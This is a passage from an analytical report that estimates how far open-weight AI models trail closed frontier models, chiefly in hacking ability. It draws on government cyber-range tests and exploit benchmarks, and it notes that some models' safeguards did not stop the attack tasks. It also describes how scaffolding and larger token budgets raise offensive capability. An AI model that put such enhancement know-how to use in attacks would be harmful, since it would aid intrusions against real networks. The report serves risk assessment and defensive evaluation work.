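The lag has probably shrunk since 2023, when no open model could match GPT-4, but most of that improvement had happened by early 2025, and there has been no clear trend since. Neither the simple ECI lags in the earlier table, which range from one to eight months, nor Raschka's release-day lags (71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro) consistently rise or fall. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, notes that every four to six months a new open model prompts new claims that the gap has never been smaller. Measurements taken just after such a release will tend to support those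 claims.

Score gaps also show no lasting change, excluding tests on which models already score near the maximum. In early 2025, Epoch AI found the best downloadable model in its data 20 points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond. In CAISI's July 2026 results, GLM-5.2 was only 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on the same test. But both scored over 90%, and GLM-5.2 still made almost twice as many mistakes.

On broader measures, the gap widens and narrows as new models are released. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models 6 points behind on 30 April. Mozilla reports a gap of 3 points on 1 September, but the index changed between those dates. On the ECI, the gap averaged 8 points in early 2026 and was 5 points by 1 September. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap of 31 points in December is on a different scale, so it can't be compared with either series.

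Epoch AI also finds that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, so the same score gap now means a shorter lag. If the frontier rose by about 7 points a year before the change and 14 after, a 7-point gap went from a lag of one year to a lag of six months. Followers could therefore have halved their lag without narrowing the score gap, by speeding up as much as the leaders did.

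### What the lags leave unexplained

None of these measurements separates the effect of cheap enhancements from the effects of larger training runs, distillation or release timing. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute do help show how much larger training runs contributed. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 133.1. DeepSeek-V3.2, released a year later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 146.5. The score rose by 13 points, almost the frontier's yearly pace, with only about 27% more compute, so the larger training run can explain very little of the gain. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was somewhat similar, with a rise of 24 points for roughly three times the compute, although the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

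Most of DeepSeek's progress must therefore have come from better methods and data. Reasoning training was surely a large part, but changes to pre-training and the outputs of stronger models may also have contributed. A benchmark score does not measure how much each one added.

The size of the lag is further evidence. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold every year. If the leaders also double the compute in their training runs each year, their effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A four-month lag then means that the leaders have about 2.3 times as much effective compute, and an eight-month lag means about 5.2 times as much. But GPT-5 probably took around 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, which would mean a lag of about 13 months if their methods were equally good.

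Followers seem to be closer to the leaders than their training compute alone would predict. Distillation, more efficient methods or training aimed at benchmarks could explain this. Leaders' delays in releasing models would also make followers look closer than they are. The calculation uses rough figures, so it is better evidence that something favours followers than of how large the effect is.

Lambert describes an advantage for followers that has little to do with distillation. Leading American companies pay very large sums for new reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep up on any test in the main index for which developers can build a similar environment. This fits Dborin's finding that open models caught up most in coding, where computers can check answers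 automatically and training material is plentiful. That finding may be the clearest sign in the lag data that enhancements help followers, but only for the skills that such environments cover. Lambert expects open developers to struggle more in fields such as law and accounting, where training data are more often private.

We would expect a roughly steady lag if leaders and followers gained equally from cheap enhancements. It would also appear if leaders gained more from each technique and followers made up the difference by copying, or if followers gained more but leaders outspent them. A shared jump in capability can shorten the measured lag for a while even when neither side gains on the other, as in the earlier worked example, so even a clear fall over a few months would not show which of these explanations is true.

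## How soon open models reach capability levels relevant to misuse

Open models may trail by four months on a general index but by much less or much more on the skills that would make a model dangerous. Hacking is the best-measured misuse risk. Testers can give a model real software or a simulated network to attack and see how far it gets.

### The UK study of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with older closed models.

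AISI first used 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually take someone with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open model still did about as well as the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

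The other tests were "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and below the frontier in hacking.

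The difference between four months and seven may be less meaningful than it looks, because leading closed models come out every few months and a lag measured against them moves in jumps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. If it had continued to keep pace, its lag on the range would also have been four months. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. A better scaffold would probably help more with planning than with missing skill.

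In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shrunk. But the newer figure comes from only two open models, and the closed models they matched all predate April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in capability AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

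The open models were also cheaper to run:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per short task | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro, per short task | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per full-length range run | about $85 | about $46 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro, per full-length range run | about $85 | $1.19 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they give little information about the hardest ones. They are also based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers.

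AISI did not tune the open models or build special software for them, and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. An attacker with enough time could do both. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed models.

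### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the UK and US governments tested it together within a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) and The Decoder both report that the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

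ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so these averages hide a sharper difference in completed attacks. The leading models achieved the most severe outcome, full control over what the target runs, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved it on any flaw, even though the average score of open models had risen 8 points in about a month.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten runs.

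One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, Kimi K3 has about the same chance of succeeding at least once in nine runs as a model with a 60% success rate has in one. Occasional success may be enough for someone who can try repeatedly, although failed attempts on a real network could alert its owners.

The agencies called the assessment preliminary. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

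### GLM-5.3 and the effect of post-training

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access at first. By September, anyone could download the weights. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* cites Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from post-training. Comparing the two is therefore an unusually direct way to see how much post-training can add to a dangerous skill.

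eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own results, which the following table sets beside the ExploitBench scores from other sources:

| Model | Released or announced | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24.4 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32.2 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 40.7 | Mosk |
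| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54.4 | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.2 | Mosk |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 78.0 | Z.ai |

Testers may have used different scaffolds and token limits, so small differences in the table mean little. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is too big to dismiss in this way. It also has independent support from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

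Z.ai did not need a new base model to raise an open model's score from less than half of Mythos Preview's to almost the same level, though none of this shows that the extra training was cheap.

GLM-5.3 was stronger at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for it, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitGym, a timed test of developing attacks, it completed 130 tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was behind the leading models.

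Epoch AI combines such results in a hacking version of its capabilities index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on this index in October, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the four months Epoch AI found for general capability in early 2026. Lyptus Research separately measured a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

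Whether Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months reaches back to Mythos Preview's announcement depends on the starting date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February 2026, well before Mythos Preview. Counting back from 16 October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Turning lags into dates

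Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. Adding each estimated lag to April gives a rough date for an open model of the same strength:

| Estimated lag | Date when an open model would match the April level |
| --- | --- |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI, 2026 models) | August to November 2026 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | late September to mid-October 2026 |
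| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) | October to November 2026 |
| 6 to 10 months (AISI, 2025 models) | October 2026 to February 2027 |

There was good reason to expect open models to take longer to match Mythos Preview. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. On that trend, closed models would not have reached its level until November 2026, and open models that stayed four to seven months behind would have matched it between March and June 2027.

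Most published forecasts expected open models to reach these capability levels sooner. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that in mid-2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that hacking abilities like those of the leading closed models were "months away" from public availability. AISI thought that open models could soon match Mythos and a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, was less definite and found that, in most assessments, China either already had such models or would develop them in slightly less than a year.

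The consultancy Booz Allen scored 18 American and Chinese models on offensive ability and predicted that most of the other 17 would match Mythos within six months, according to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026). Mythos scored 80, and the next model it lists, Grok-4.5, scored 49. The article appeared on 4 September, so the forecast runs until about March 2027. This forecast is more demanding because it requires most of the field to catch up, whereas a single open model is enough to make the ability widely available.

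### What had happened by December 2026

By the end of September, Anthropic thought that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's had arrived. Its researchers named GLM-5.3 as one in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it competes with Z.ai and had predicted this spread when it launched Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3's result as close to Mythos Preview's level, which fits the ExploitBench scores. Lambert, who had criticised alarm about open models, also accepts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold.

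The case became stronger with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 23 October, followed by the weights in early November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to perform at that level on AISI's three new ranges, which have stronger security than the older ones. Mythos 5 came out in June and scored well above Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

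| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life (small company network with basic protections) | 3 of 10 runs completed, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 runs completed, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced (better protected, and the model starts outside it) | 1 of 10 runs completed | none completed, best run reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy (no known weakness) | none of 12 runs completed | none of 12 runs completed |

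With so few runs, one model could be substantially better than the other without the table showing it. AISI did not test exploit development this time, so the result does not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5's ExploitBench score. But on attacks against whole networks, an open model had at least come close to the best closed models of June, and by implication to those of April.

A successful run cost about $42, not counting failed runs. If a failed run costs about the same, a model that succeeds three times in ten costs about $140 per success, and one that succeeds once in ten costs about $420.

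Open models therefore reached roughly the April level between August and early November, depending on the skill and how close a match is required. This is four to seven months after Mythos Preview, the same range that AISI estimated in July by comparing open models with closed ones from before the April jump. The agencies that said "months" were right. An estimate of nearly a year was too long for hacking, and the projection from the old trend was also too slow. The April jump put closed models seven months ahead of schedule, but it did not lengthen their lead over open models by seven months.

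Post-training is a large part of the reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, so both of the open models that reached the April level did so without a new base model. But Moonshot says it used substantially more compute for post-training than before. Post-training Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore have been expensive in absolute terms, even if it cost little compared with training Kimi K3.

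Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, and it refused none of the tasks. The cut may have had more effect on exploit development, which AISI did not test. General skill at planning and programming may be enough for attacks on whole networks, in which case removing hacking data would achieve little.

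By then, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra models had solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had both failed to solve it. So the best closed models were still several months ahead, even though an open model had passed the capability level that had worried governments in April. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

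### Could an enhanced model get there earlier?

These dates come from tests in fairly standard set-ups, and the right scaffold can change the result a lot. In Booz Allen's tests, a Claude Sonnet model scored only 13 by itself but performed comparably to Mythos when connected to software built for offensive operations. CBINEWS also reports Booz Allen's view that such software lowers the expertise a user needs.

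If that result generalises, some open models may have been capable of Mythos-level attacks before April, and the delay was in building the software around them. But it is one company's result on its own index, Sonnet is a closed model, and the software may suit those tasks unusually well.

Using more tokens on each attempt can also make a model more capable. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers raised the token budget from two million to ten million. The frontier's task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the increase equaled about ten months of progress. If an open model gained as much, giving it five times the tokens would more than make up for a six-month lag behind a closed model on the smaller budget. Leading developers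 can use larger budgets too, but that does not make the open model less capable. A measured lag therefore gives the latest plausible date for an open model to reach a capability threshold more reliably than the earliest.

### Biology and chemistry

Evidence for biology and chemistry is much more limited. A comparable study would run open and closed models on the same laboratory tasks and match them by release date, as AISI did for hacking. AISI cautions that its hacking results do not support conclusions about other abilities.

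AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It also cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general capability. Together, these findings suggest that open models would pass the same expert baselines within a year of closed models.

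That inference could be wrong in either direction. The best open models score only a few points below the best closed models on the science test GPQA Diamond, so they may be closer in textbook knowledge than the general lag suggests. But much practical laboratory knowledge is not in textbooks, and developers can't automatically check a model's advice on an experiment the way they can check a program. The reinforcement learning that brought GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview may therefore carry over poorly to biology. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, though Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are a reason not to rely on this without testing.

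Enabling a novice to do an expert's work is also a different threshold from outperforming experts on questions in their field, and it is the one that matters for most misuse. Measuring it requires an experiment comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. The lag between models on written questions would be at best a rough guide to the lag in reaching this threshold.

### What a test score leaves out

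Even AISI's harder ranges have no active defenders, human or automated, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Both Doing Life ranges were built with a route to the goal, and none of the three includes the cloud services that many companies use. When Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI and CAISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The failures on Zero Energy suggest that good basic security was still enough to stop the best open model in November.

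An attack's success also depends on the person running it. Specialists at AISI set up the tests, gave the model its tools and chose its goal. A criminal has to do this without their help, and also has to pick a worthwhile target, profit from the attack and avoid arrest. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. Almost any criminal group could afford that, but Lambert points out that an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack.

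Suppose an attack needs three steps, and a model raises the chance of success at one of them from 10% to 80%. If the other two each succeed 20% of the time, the overall chance rises from 0.4% to 3.2%. The attack still fails 97% of the time, so a model can score high on one step and still cause little visible harm. But an attacker who can try 100 independent targets goes from a 33% chance of at least one success to a 96% chance. Hackers can easily repeat attempts like this, but makers of biological weapons can't, because each attempt takes materials, equipment and weeks of skilled work.

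How quickly the release of a capable model leads to damage depends on how many people would use it to do harm. No test measures that intent, and there is little direct evidence of how many people have it. Lambert offered some reassurance in early October, writing that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little sign that much had changed, and that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine.

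A few weeks later Lambert was less sure. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software had come to light, which some people called "Black October", and the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert still expected the industry to cope, at considerable expense, but no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the same month is weak evidence either way, because that industry has a long history of large thefts. The flaws are also hard to interpret, because defenders with strong models would produce a surge of disclosures too, and each disclosure leads to a repair as well as a risk.
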